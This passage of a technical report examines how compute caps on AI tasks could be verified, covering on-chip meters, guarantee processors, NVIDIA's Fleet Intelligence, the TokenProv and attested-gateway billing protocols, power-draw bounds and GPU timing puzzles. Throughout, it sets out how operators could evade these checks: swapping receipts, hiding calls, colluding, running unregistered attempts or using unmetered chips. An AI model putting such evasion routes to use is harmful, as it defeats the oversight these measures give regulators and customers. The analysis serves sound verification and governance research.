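
To cap a single task this way, the operator could restart the chip, which clears the allowance, and then request a licence just large enough for the task. Petrie's licences are much larger. He assumes each block gets about two a day, and an A100 at its peak rate could do over 1,100 tasks of the size in the example in half a day. Smaller licences would require changes to parts of the design. One variant of the block, meant to protect against faulty random number generators, burns out a microscopic fuse for every licence. Its 2,000 fuses would last five years with daily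 licences, but only about 21 hours with one licence per task on a chip running at its peak rate.

The units would also need refining, because a block that routes data counts packets, not FLOP, and two programs that do the same arithmetic may move different amounts of data. An operator could try to exploit this by rewriting its software to use the metered circuits less. Petrie considers the extreme case, a program that uses only pathways without security blocks, and recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure no such pathways exist. The audit would stop programs from bypassing the meter completely, but it would not stop an operator from getting more arithmetic out of each unit of allowance.

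### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a meter that sits beside the AI chip instead of inside it. A sealed enclosure holds the chip and a second, much simpler "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If somebody tries to break the seal, the enclosure wipes the signing keys. The designers want the guarantee processor to be open source so that rival states can all inspect it.

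Large jobs run on many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, which makes it easy to count the same work twice. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B. Chip B does another 1,000 and sends the new result back, labelled with the running total of 3,000. If chip A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

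Their solution is to keep a separate entry for each chip:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to erase any stored data.
2. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session number and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor puts its whole log at the front of the message. The log lists every chip that has contributed so far, with its count.
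4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any chips that are new to its own log. For those already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

In the example, chip A's log ends with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B. The log needs under 30 bytes per chip, so it would take about 30 megabytes for a million chips and a few hundred bytes for the eight in a typical server. When a result leaves the system, it includes a signed copy of the log showing the work of every chip that could have influenced it.

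Of the methods so far, only this one tries to deal with hints from work done elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne treat all outside data as suspect. The guarantee processor logs a hash of it, and the operator must show that an auditor has approved the data or prove that it has existed for a minimum time. For training, a long minimum works well. If a system stops at 10^26 FLOP and accepts only data at least three months old, an operator would need about 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting.

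An agent can't work under such a rule, because it needs today's web pages and the output of the command it has just run. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of unexplained data, provided the guarantee processor keeps a running total. That makes sense for training, where a useful shortcut probably takes up a lot of data, but the key step in solving a hard problem may fit into a sentence.

The operator reports only the best of the ten attempts at one question. If they all run on the same chip, one after another, the log includes every attempt, because the local count doesn't stop. If they run at once on ten chips and an ordinary computer outside the system picks the best, the log of the chip that produced it contains only that chip's own work, because the other nine never send it anything. Petrie and Aarne mention this exception in a footnote, giving failed attempts at generating reasoning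 as their example. The verifier would have to know that there were ten chips and collect the logs from all of them.

The method also assumes that each chip's own count is correct. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from the performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or an estimate based on power use. The guarantee processor could also recompute a random sample of the chip's results. They suggest giving the processor roughly 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power for this. The sample can confirm that the chip did the work the operator declared, but it doesn't directly rule out extra work.

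### How long on-chip meters would take

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of his four grades, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype, but it measures power. Ansari says Petrie's blocks are exposed and spread across the chip, with no single barrier to protect them. He considers the guarantee processor easier to protect, but says it is a single point of failure and that nobody has published figures for how much it would slow the chip down. He would use the existing counters for domestic regulation, where operators mostly cooperate, and develop guarantee processors for treaties.

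He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, with one to four years to change all the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop being useful in frontier AI development. They think replacing the network card, which other companies can already make, would be quicker than changing the chip.

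Both estimates are probably too optimistic for a cap on one task. An old chip drops out of frontier development because a developer can't train a competitive model on it, but it can still run a model that answers questions. An A100 from 2020 is adequate for the task in the example and will still be adequate when every new chip has a meter. An operator could keep a few old machines to exceed the cap. The verifier would have to find the unmetered chips or wait for them to wear out.

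### Dividing a chip's total between tasks

Even if a chip's meter is accurate and impossible to forge, it only gives a total for the whole chip. To save money, operators run requests in batches, so that the chip reads the model's weights from memory once and uses them to produce the next token for every request. No counter on the chip records which customer each multiplication was for.

Suppose a chip generates two million tokens with the 30-billion-parameter model, and its meter reads 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, as the rule of thumb predicts. The operator's scheduling records show ten tasks of 200,000 tokens each, all within their caps, but one task actually used 380,000 tokens and the other nine used 180,000 each. The total is the same, so the verifier cannot tell from the meter reading that the records are false.

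Petrie and Aarne describe the same problem for a whole data centre. A developer could claim to use 80% of its computing for serving customers and 20% for training, while using all of it for one large training run. Their FLOP log doesn't help much with shared chips, because it adds up everything the chip has done since it was last switched on. That total is a valid upper limit for one request among thousands, but it is too high to be useful.

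A verifier with honest scheduling records could calculate each task's share of the total FLOP, because each token needs about the same arithmetic, apart from attention. Dividing chip time is more arbitrary. If 20 requests share a chip for an hour, we could count three minutes for each, as an equal share, or the full hour for each, because each was on the chip throughout. With an equal split, a task's counted time goes up when other requests finish early, although its own work hasn't changed. A cap on chip time needs a rule for this, and the operator shouldn't be free to choose the rule afterwards.

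The simplest way to avoid the problem is to give the capped task a chip to itself. The chip's total then belongs entirely to the task, and nobody needs the scheduling records. This is expensive. In the hour-long run on one A100, the task would use about 1% of the arithmetic the chip could do, and the operator couldn't sell the rest. That may be a reasonable price for a few dangerous or politically sensitive tasks a year, but a company with a million capped tasks a day couldn't work that way.

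The other customers could also check their own shares. If nine customers each confirm that they received 180,000 tokens, the tenth task must account for the remaining 380,000. This works only if the other customers are real and the verifier can reach them. An operator could invent a customer to account for the excess, and it has good confidentiality reasons not to name the real ones. Customers also can't count their own hidden tokens. An attested scheduler would be more reliable, because the verifier could approve the software that assigns each token to a task. But the chip's meter would then mainly be a check on the software meter's total.

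### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence records

Outsiders already receive some measurements from inside other people's data centres. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an optional monitoring service, later named Fleet Intelligence, and said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends readings to a service that NVIDIA runs for free. The program is open source, and according to Converge Digest it only reads data and doesn't change settings.

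According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the program sends a description of each machine once, and again if something changes, along with ongoing measurements. For the GPU, these cover power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and error events (NVIDIA, 2026). The program also monitors the main processor, disks and network.

That list doesn't include FLOP, tokens or tasks. Utilisation normally means the share of time the GPU was running something, and a GPU can be busy the whole time while doing little arithmetic. The readings could still help with a cap set in chip time. They could show that a supposedly idle chip was busy, and because they go to an outside company as they are taken, they are harder to rewrite later than a file on the operator's disk. The service can also use attestation to confirm that a GPU is genuine and its configuration hasn't been tampered with,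 although NVIDIA offers this for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and not for the H100's generation. However, the program that sends the readings runs on the operator's own server, and a genuine GPU doesn't guarantee that this program reports accurately.

The service has become less voluntary, for reasons that have little to do with metering. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved them through other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that they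 will have to report where their chips are for US government audits. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time.

The requirement covers which chips a company has and where they are, not what the chips compute. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a company that doesn't comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It also hasn't given a starting date or explained exactly how it will establish locations during an audit.

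Tom's Hardware had earlier reported that NVIDIA was developing software to estimate a chip's location partly from network delays. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance, much as elapsed time limits how much work a chip can have done. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a worldwide network of several dozen such servers, which is cheap compared with a new chip design.

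For a compute cap, a reliable register would provide the number of chips, which the verifier's clock can't measure, at least for companies that have to enrol. It wouldn't identify who is using the chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use computing power hosted abroad without importing any components. An operator under a cap could likewise rent a registered chip in another country and run the undeclared part of its task there.

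## Adding separate model calls into one task total

Each model call has its own usage figure, so the verifier has to find all the figures for one task. A chip's meter presents the opposite difficulty, because it produces one total for many tasks.

### Why a task is harder to cap than a call

A customer caps a single call by setting a maximum output length, and the server stops when the answer reaches it. An agent's task has no single server to enforce a cap across all its calls. Nobody can list those calls when the user authorises the task, because the agent chooses later calls after reading the results of earlier ones and retries calls that fail.

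A task may also split into branches that run at the same time, and each branch can overshoot the limit, as threads can under Anthropic's session budgets. A harness can prevent this by reserving tokens before each call starts, but only if all branches share the same token balance.

Separate limits on the parts of a task may not limit the whole. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two steps of a job that can each send the other back to be redone. If each step has its own repair allowance, this can go on forever without either allowance running out, because redoing a step restores the allowance it had already used. Their harness therefore has one repair allowance for the whole job and reads the number of repairs used from a saved log, so a crash and restart can't reset the count.

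Many agents send their calls through a broker, a service that picks a provider for each call and passes the request on. The harness can log what it requested and the broker can log where each request went, but each provider can log only the calls it ran. If a task uses three providers, none of them can tell from its own logs whether the task has exceeded its cap.

### TokenProv: one signed budget for the whole task

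Du and colleagues designed the TokenProv protocol to reconcile these partial views for billing. It produces the total that someone verifying a compute cap would also need.

1. The user signs an authorisation for the task. It lists the providers, models and pricing rules the user will accept, and sets maximum amounts for tokens, attempts, retries and spending.
2. The harness gives every call a new identifier and signs a record that links the call to the authorisation. A retry gets its own identifier, with a link to the attempt it replaces.
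3. The harness hands the call to the broker, and the broker hands it to a provider. At each handoff the sender signs, then the receiver checks the contents and countersigns. Both keep a copy. The provider's countersignature is its acceptance of the call.
4. The provider runs the call and signs a receipt for the usage and the charge. The usage has separate counts for newly processed input, cached input, additions to the cache, reasoning and output. An attested program or a cryptographic proof can support these counts.
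5. When every call has ended, the harness signs a summary of the task's history. The broker and the harness both sign the bill and enter it in a shared ledger, which refuses a second bill for the same authorisation.
6. An auditor collects the records, along with any handoffs that the parties submit separately, and matches acceptances to receipts.

The matching rule is that, for every call c,

number of receipts for c = 1 if the evidence shows that a provider accepted c, and 0 if it does not.

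A call that fails after the provider has accepted it still needs a receipt. The auditor recalculates the charge for each call from its usage and the agreed prices, then adds up the charges and any permitted fees. The audit succeeds only if this total equals the bill and is no more than the user's maximum. The auditor also checks the verified usage against the token limit.

### Three calls and a swapped receipt

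Suppose that the user authorises up to 200,000 output tokens and 450,000 units of money. An input token costs one unit and an output token costs two, the same ratio that Du and colleagues use in their own examples. The agent makes three calls:

| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | Charge in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 60,000 | 130,000 |
| B | 20,000 | 90,000 | 200,000 |
| C | 30,000 | 70,000 | 170,000 |
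| Total | 60,000 | 220,000 | 500,000 |

The task has broken both limits. To hide this, the broker leaves out the receipt for B and includes the receipt for A twice. The bill still has three receipts, all with valid signatures, but they add up to 190,000 output tokens and 430,000 units. A verifier that checked each receipt separately and then added them up would wrongly conclude that the task had kept to its limits.

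TokenProv's auditor compares the identifiers. The providers accepted A, B and C once each, but the bill has two receipts for A and none for B, so the bill fails the audit.

A more careful broker could submit records for only A and C and omit the acceptance of B too. Those records would be consistent with one another and show 130,000 output tokens. But the provider that ran B has its own copy of the handoff, signed by the broker, and can send it straight to the auditor. It has good reason to, because the broker owes it 200,000 units.

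A broker that wanted to inflate the bill would make the opposite swap, counting B twice and leaving out A, for a total of 570,000 units. The matching rule detects both swaps, which makes TokenProv more useful for a cap than statistical tests of token counts, which are mainly used to detect over-reporting.

TokenProv also includes in each record a reference to the authorisation it came from. Du and colleagues inserted genuine records from one request into another that used the same call label. Checks that looked at each record in its original context passed all 1,500 of these transplants, while TokenProv used the reference to reject every one. But the ledger only prevents an authorisation from being billed twice, so a user could still exceed a cap by signing two authorisations for one task. To prevent this, the verifier would need some control over who can issue authorisations.

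### What TokenProv costs, and how it did against attacks

The prototype ran on a server with eight GPUs, using five models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each request consisted of eight model calls in sequence. Throughput was between 94.4% and 107.4% of what the same workload achieved without TokenProv. The protocol can't make a model faster, so the figures above 100% probably reflect variation between runs on the shared GPUs. For one model, requests took 8.8% longer on average over three rounds, but 42.7% longer in the third round.

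The time spent outside the model is a steadier measure. It was 54 to 66 milliseconds per request while the calls were running, or about 7 to 8 milliseconds per call. Audit, storage and settlement added more afterwards. For the smallest model, all the processing outside the model took about 152 milliseconds per request, compared with nearly 19 seconds for the whole request. Long tasks should be manageable too, since building a history of 512 calls took less than a second, and so did auditing it. But all the parties' software ran on the same server, so these times exclude the network delays between a real harness, broker and provider.

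In TokenProv's attack tests, an adversary altered bills, duplicated or removed receipts, hid accepted calls and swapped models. It could sign the false records with the harness's and broker's real keys. It had up to 16 attempts in each of 100 episodes, and after each failure it learned which check had caught it. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts. In every episode, the first attack succeeded against a simpler log that only authenticated individual records.

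A third system, which matched handoffs, calls and receipts but lacked TokenProv's stronger checks on the provider, also rejected all 1,600, so the matching seems to account for most of TokenProv's rejections. The tests kept the user's authorisation and the independently held handoffs out of the attacker's reach, so the results cover only cases where an honest party still has the evidence.

The prototype provides less evidence that each provider's count is right. In the throughput tests, the usage figures depended on the provider's signature. Du and colleagues also tested cryptographic proofs, and found that postponing them until the audit cut the protocol's processing time during an eight-call request from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. But those proofs covered the charge calculation and the request's identity, not the model's execution, so a provider that generated 90,000 tokens and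 signed for 50,000 could pass them.

TokenProv's guarantee covers only the calls that appear in authenticated evidence. If a call left no signed record, or nobody submitted the record by the deadline, the auditor has nothing to match. An audit missing required evidence counts as incomplete, and anyone verifying a cap should probably treat that as a failure. Otherwise an operator that exceeded the cap could avoid failing by withholding evidence.

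### A harness that declares its limit first

TokenProv checks the budget at the audit, after the computation has happened, so the user can refuse to pay for an overrun but can't undo it. The harness in *Bounded Loops* instead stops a job at limits on attempts, tokens and elapsed time that were fixed in its settings before the job began.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the attempt limit, set at ten, on jobs designed to need between one and 16 attempts. The number of attempts matched the prediction in all nine cases, and the jobs that needed 12 and 16 stopped at ten.

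The harness keeps a ledger so that others can check a job's total later. Each row records the result of an attempt, the budget it used and a hash of the previous row. Anyone with a copy of the job's folder can recompute the hashes and add up the attempts without rerunning anything or trusting the harness. When a job reaches its ceiling of ten attempts, the harness adds an eleventh row to record the stop. Each row therefore also shows whether an attempt took place, so that people checking the ledger can leave the stop out of the total.

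If somebody edits a row in the middle of the ledger, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next row. An edit to the last row, which holds the final result, escapes this check because no later row stores its hash. The hashes also use no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute them all and produce a false ledger that passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend giving the latest hash to an outside witness, because the operator can't change a copy it doesn't control. They consider a hash shown on the operator's own screen weak evidence, an append-only log better, and a countersignature from a service that the job can't reach better still.

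An attempt is also much larger than a call, because the harness can hand each attempt to a complete commercial agent, which may call its model dozens of times before it returns. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four such agents on four jobs each, the ledger recorded the attempts exactly, but token and cost figures were unavailable because the connection they used didn't read the providers' usage reports. A verifier could use those ledgers to confirm a cap on attempts but not a cap on tokens.

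The researchers found limits in their own software that the settings declared but nothing enforced. The limit on elapsed time had a similar fault. An earlier version checked it only between attempts, so a job with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt. After fixing this, the researchers noticed that 65 of their 69 ready-made jobs allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, although a real agent took a median of 48 seconds for one. Nobody had noticed the mismatch before because the limit had never stopped anything. For several releases, even the chain of hashes existed only in the paper's proof, not in the software.

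### An attested gateway on live calls

Putting the broker's software in a TEE protects it from the broker's owner. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) did this for a gateway, which does the same job as a broker here. Their concern goes beyond billing, as they cite a study of 428 gateway services that found some inserting malicious code into the tool calls they returned.

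The client sends each request with a contract that lists the providers and models allowed to handle the request and the failures that justify moving to a fallback. The contract also limits the number of attempts and fixes the prices. The gateway's owner has its own signed policy, and the protected software allows only what both documents permit. If the client allows five attempts and the owner allows three, the limit is three.

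At the end, the software signs a close-out record listing every attempt, with the reported usage, the charge and a hash of the response. The client checks the record against its own copies of the contract and the response. In one test, a provider failed and a fallback answered, but the record left out the failure. The client's software rejected the record because the contract allowed that fallback only after a failure.

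The charge for a successful request is

charge = (p₁ × new input + p₂ × cached input + p₃ × output) / 1,000,000,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are prices per million tokens. Suppose they are $2, $0.20 and $10. A request with 10,000 new input tokens, 20,000 cached ones and 70,000 output tokens then costs $0.724.

Wang and Tian ran the gateway on Amazon's Nitro platform and sent 30 live requests through it to a commercial model recorded as gpt-5.5. All 30 finished with a signed record that the client accepted. Each contract named only one provider and model, so the live trial involved no fallbacks. The researchers tested those with simulated responses. On a separate machine without a TEE, the protection added about 0.44 milliseconds to response times when requests came one at a time, and peak throughput was 79% of an unprotected gateway's.

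The token counts in the record come from the provider. The gateway can show that it received those counts over an authenticated connection and applied the right prices, but it can't monitor the provider's chips. Its signature protects the charge from tampering by the gateway's owner, but doesn't make the provider's counts more accurate. If the provider in the example had reported 50,000 output tokens instead of 70,000, the gateway would have signed a charge of $0.524 and the client would have accepted it.

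Adding up the close-out records would also leave out some of the work. The charge includes only the attempt that succeeded, even if a provider generated thousands of tokens for an earlier attempt that timed out. If an answer breaks off partway, the software signs no close-out record. The gateway's owner can also withhold a record, and Wang and Tian state that their protocol doesn't guarantee a complete log. The sum is therefore a lower bound on the task's usage, even when every provider reports honestly.

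### Prepaying for a task

A buyer knows how much money it has paid without needing anyone's signature. It can also pay a fixed sum in advance and refuse to pay more. The provider then bears the cost of any overrun, so it has its own reason to stop the task on time.

A fixed sum limits the number of tokens if the buyer knows the lowest price at which they might be sold:

output tokens ≤ sum paid / lowest price per output token.

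At two units per output token, a prepayment of 400,000 units can buy at most 200,000 output tokens. In the three-call task, A and B would use 330,000 units and leave 70,000. The prompt for C would cost 30,000 of those, and the remaining 40,000 would pay for 20,000 output tokens. The task would stop at a total of 170,000 output tokens, which is under the cap. Because input also uses up some of the prepayment, this limit can stop a task before it reaches the cap, but it won't let the task exceed it.

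The calculation fails if the price can change. If the provider halves its prices for a promotion, the same 400,000 units could buy 400,000 output tokens. TokenProv and the attested gateway deal with this by fixing the price list before the call runs. A flat monthly subscription sets no limit. A cap in FLOP also requires the price per FLOP for every model the task might use, because a provider may sell tokens from a large model cheaply to attract customers.

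Prepayment covers only the work that the provider charges for. A provider that makes ten attempts and bills for the best one has done ten times the computation for the same money. It pays for the chips and electricity itself, so it normally has a reason not to do this, but it might accept the cost to look better than its competitors.

It also matters whose spending the cap is meant to limit. A customer guarding against a runaway agent can rely on its own payments. A regulator that wants to limit the customer can't, because the customer may have accounts with other providers. If the buyer and the provider are the same company, the payment is an internal accounting entry at a price the company sets.

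### When one company holds every key

A signature shows that the holder of a key agreed to a statement, but the statement can still be false. Two signatures are better evidence when a false statement would hurt one of the signers. A provider wants payment for every call it ran, and a customer doesn't want to pay for calls that never happened, so a count they both sign is probably close to the true number.

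Du and colleagues tested what happens when parties cooperate to deceive the auditor. When the broker and the provider colluded, the auditor rejected all 500 false histories, because the honest harness had kept a handoff that contradicted them. The auditor accepted all 500 when the harness and the broker hid a call and no conflicting handoff existed, and again when the harness, broker and provider agreed on a consistent false story. The signatures were valid in every case, and nobody outside the group had a record that contradicted the story.

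An AI laboratory that runs its own agent on its own chips can understate a task's total without colluding with anyone. It writes the authorisation, operates the harness, assigns the calls to machines and runs the model, so it holds all the keys that TokenProv uses. It can run a fourth call without signing anything, or rewrite the whole of a ledger like the one in *Bounded Loops*. An attested gateway would sign whatever usage the laboratory's own servers reported. No outside provider or customer is involved who would check the total because their money depended on it.

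A board could require the laboratory to run certain tasks on another company's service, which would give that company a financial reason to count the usage. This is practical for models the company already offers, but a laboratory may be unwilling to hand over the weights of its unreleased models, whose internal use is likely to cause the most concern.

Alternatively, an outside witness could countersign the laboratory's records while the task runs, but like an outside log of receipts, it would miss anything the laboratory never submitted. Even if the laboratory had to register each attempt before starting it, it could run ten unregistered attempts, then register an eleventh with the same prompt and seed as the one that worked. If each attempt used 30,000 tokens, the laboratory would have generated 330,000 tokens, but the witness would have an authentic, timely record of only 30,000.

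## Detecting computation that was never declared

A laboratory that holds every signing key can leave a model call out of its records, but the call still has to run on a chip. The chip draws power, the model takes up memory, and the result usually leaves the building over a cable. A verifier can measure all three from outside, with instruments the operator doesn't control.

### Subtracting the declared work

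In compute accounting, the verifier checks the declared work, then subtracts it from the total work the machines could have done in the same period. The remainder is the most work that could have gone undeclared.

Suppose an operator runs one A100 for an hour and declares 40 tasks, each the size of the running example. These tasks account for about 1,540 of the hour's 3,600 peak-seconds, which leaves room for another 53. But an honest operator might get no more work out of the chip, because a chip that is generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The other 2,060 or so peak-seconds include both idle capacity and any undeclared work, and subtraction alone can't separate them.

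To narrow the gap, the verifier needs to know how much computation the chip did, or at least how much an honest run of the declared work would have required. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the total with power meters and similar sensors. They list as open problems how to predict the best utilisation a given workload could achieve on given machines, and how much power it should draw at that utilisation.

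Even an exact count of the chip's operations wouldn't match the declared work. When a model trains, a forward pass produces activations, and a backward pass uses them to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Storing all the activations takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the backward pass takes 4. Repeating the whole forward pass adds another 2, so the chip does 8 FLOP for every 6 that the training requires.

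A verifier that doesn't allow for recomputing activations will accuse an honest developer of hiding a quarter of its computation. But allowing for it lets a developer that stores its activations claim to recompute them and use that computation for something else. Inference raises similar problems. A server that runs short of memory may drop its stored work on one request and redo it later, and speculative decoding produces drafts that never reach the output.

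Replay may help settle which operations ran. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests using exact replay to recover the batch sizes, the software and how the operator split the model across chips. The verifier could then simulate how full the memory and how busy the arithmetic units must have been, and compare that with the number of tokens produced. He says others are working on this but have not yet published it.

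### Why one power reading fits many workloads

Every operation takes energy, so electricity use seems a natural measure of how much a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a trusted meter on the power feed could rule out. Their model of a chip's power is

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

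The overhead is what the hardware draws whether or not it is computing, such as leakage current and cooling.

Even after subtracting overhead, a verifier cannot work out the number of operations from a power reading alone, because the energy per operation varies. It depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, how far the data travels through memory, and the voltage. The operator controls all of these, and the meter measures only their combined effect. For example, a chip draws 100 watts for computation whether it does 50 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each or 100 trillion per second at 1 picojoule each.

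Reading the meter more often doesn't help in this model. The energy per operation and the overhead can change from moment to moment, so a verifier can learn no more about the total computation from a detailed trace than from the sum of the energy readings. Kimpson and colleagues point out that real chips can't change their power arbitrarily fast, so a verifier that modelled this limit could probably learn more from the trace.

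### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The verifier can still set a bound, because hidden work has to fit within two limits. The energy limit comes from the total on the meter, which must look like honest work:

hidden operations ≤ [D × (e_high − e_low) + U] / e_hidden.

Here D is the number of declared operations, and U is the uncertainty in the overhead energy. An honest operation could use between e_low and e_high of energy, and a hidden operation uses at least e_hidden. The top line is the energy that honest work might have used but perhaps didn't. It grows with D, so an operator who declares more work can hide more computation.

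If the declared work uses a fraction h of the chip's capacity, hidden work can use at most the remaining 1 − h. An A100 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit numbers, so if the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work is 8-bit, the limit rises to 2 × (1 − h) of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

To put numbers into these formulas, the researchers measured an A100 in three ways. They multiplied matrices in 60 combinations of number format, values and memory location, and the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. Number format had the largest effect, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values changed it by a factor of 1.9, and memory location hardly changed it. The 16-bit runs alone ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

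They also took 25 power readings with no declared work running. The card drew 62.9 watts when cold and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work, which gives an uncertainty of 41.2 watts once they allow for a 5% error in the meter. They then added 8-bit multiplications to a fixed ten-second run and measured how much more energy the run used. Each added operation took at least 0.51 picojoules.

With these values, the energy limit on hidden work is about 2.14h + 0.26, as a multiple of the chip's capacity in the declared 16-bit format. This limit rises with h while the capacity limit falls, so the verifier's worst case is where the two limits are equal, at h = 0.42. The hidden work there is 1.16 times the 16-bit capacity, which is possible because the chip does 8-bit operations faster.

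This worst case is pessimistic because it assumes the least demanding declared work, the lowest overhead and the least demanding hidden work together, which may not be possible. Kimpson and colleagues showed hidden work of at least 0.41 on real hardware.

### How far extra checks narrow the bound

The figure of 1.16 is for a verifier that has already confirmed that the declared work ran and which number format it used. Kimpson and colleagues then add more conditions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The table converts the results into peak-seconds for one A100 running for an hour and into copies of the 200,000-token task.

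| Condition added | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | Peak-seconds in one hour | Copies of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted meter, with declared work and number format confirmed | 1.16 | 4,180 | 109 |
| Verifier re-executes the declared work and measures its energy | 0.34 | 1,220 | 32 |
| Hidden work takes as much energy as a real 8-bit model layer | 0.071 | 256 | 7 |
| Overhead is that of a card already in use, not a cold one | 0.059 | 212 | 5.5 |

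The task needs 38 peak-seconds. The 0.41 shown on real hardware comes to about 1,480 peak-seconds, enough for 38 copies of the task. Even under the strictest bound, an operator could run the task five more times undetected.

These conditions are also hard to meet. Re-execution gives the right energy figure only if the verifier knows what clock speed the operator's chip ran at, because the voltage depends on it. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock, but no method of measuring it is ready for use, and without one the bound stays near 1. The 0.34 figure also depends on an assumption about how closely the verifier's hardware matches the operator's. Four A100s agreed to within 2% or 3%, but the researchers did not test other types of chip.

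The condition on model layers assumes that the hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as the model layer tested. The 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which takes little energy but is useless. A layer from a trained language model, running on real text, took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy allows at most about a fifth as many operations. Kimpson and colleagues tested only two configurations of that layer, and they don't claim that all useful work takes as much energy.

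Other parts of the study also favour the verifier. The researchers read the chip's own energy counter, whereas a meter on the power feed would also register cooling and conversion losses, making the overhead less certain. They couldn't control the clock, so they did not measure the effect of voltage, which they estimate at a factor of about 1.5. They also measured only matrix multiplications that kept the arithmetic units busy, and they expect memory location to matter much more in work limited by memory speed, as generating text one token at a time usually is.

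### Setting the cap in joules

Most of this uncertainty comes from converting energy into operations. If the cap is in joules or kilowatt-hours, no conversion is needed, and a trusted meter gives an upper bound on the energy used by everything that ran on its supply. The verifier needs to calibrate the meter and make sure the machine has no other source of power.

The biggest difficulty with an energy cap on a small task is overhead, the energy the card uses even when idle. At 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, the arithmetic in the running example takes 3.7 to 7.3 watt-hours, while an idle A100 would use 63 to 96 watt-hours in an hour. The energy reading for an hour-long task therefore mostly reflects how long the card was on, and a cap loose enough to allow the declared computation could also allow many more operations in the same hour.

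The energy cap is also a poor measure of how much computation the operator did. In the study, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive ones on the same A100. An operator can do more computation under the same cap by switching to a smaller number format. Newer chips also generally do more work per joule, so a cap fixed in joules allows more computation with each generation. Whoever sets the cap must also specify whether it covers the main processor, the network equipment and the cooling, which all draw power for the task.

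Like an on-chip counter, the meter gives only one total when several tasks share a machine.

### Giving the chip something to do

A verifier can also test a chip by setting it a calculation and timing the reply. If the chip is running something else, the reply comes late. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents four such tests, designed for a verifier that trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer.

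- In a hash puzzle, the chip tries one input after another until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. No shortcut is known, so the time taken reflects how much of the chip was free.
- In a sequential delay, the chip squares a large number over and over. Each step needs the result of the one before, so spreading a chain over more processors doesn't speed it up.
- In a matrix puzzle, the chip multiplies large matrices on its tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic for AI models. The verifier checks the product cheaply with Freivalds's method.
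- In a memory test, the verifier first loads random data into the GPU's memory. Later, at an unpredictable moment, it asks for a calculation that has to read that data.

The puzzles took longer when the GPU was also doing other work. On an Nvidia T4, a language model with 7 billion parameters delayed the hash puzzles more than one with 1.1 billion, and matrix puzzles on an H100 followed the same pattern. For the memory test, the researchers used 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100. The reply took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's ordinary memory than when it was in the GPU's. Running a 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory, which detectably delayed the reply.

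The puzzles only work while they are running, and running them continuously raised power use and slowed the legitimate model on the same chip. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and barely affected speed, but it took up most of the GPU's memory.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. They set no threshold for deciding that a chip is running undeclared computation, and they give no rates of false alarms or missed cases.

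Detecting one small task this way would be difficult. Suppose a chip is meant to spend an hour on hash puzzles and the operator also runs the 38-peak-second task, which takes at least 1% of the hour. The puzzles would take about 1% longer on average. But finding the right input is a matter of luck, so solving times follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean. The average of n puzzles therefore has a random error of about 1/√n of the mean. To reduce that error to 1%, the verifier would need 10,000 puzzles, or nearly three every second. Sequential delays vary much less, but they mainly use the chip's general-purpose cores, so they are probably less sensitive to work on the tensor cores.

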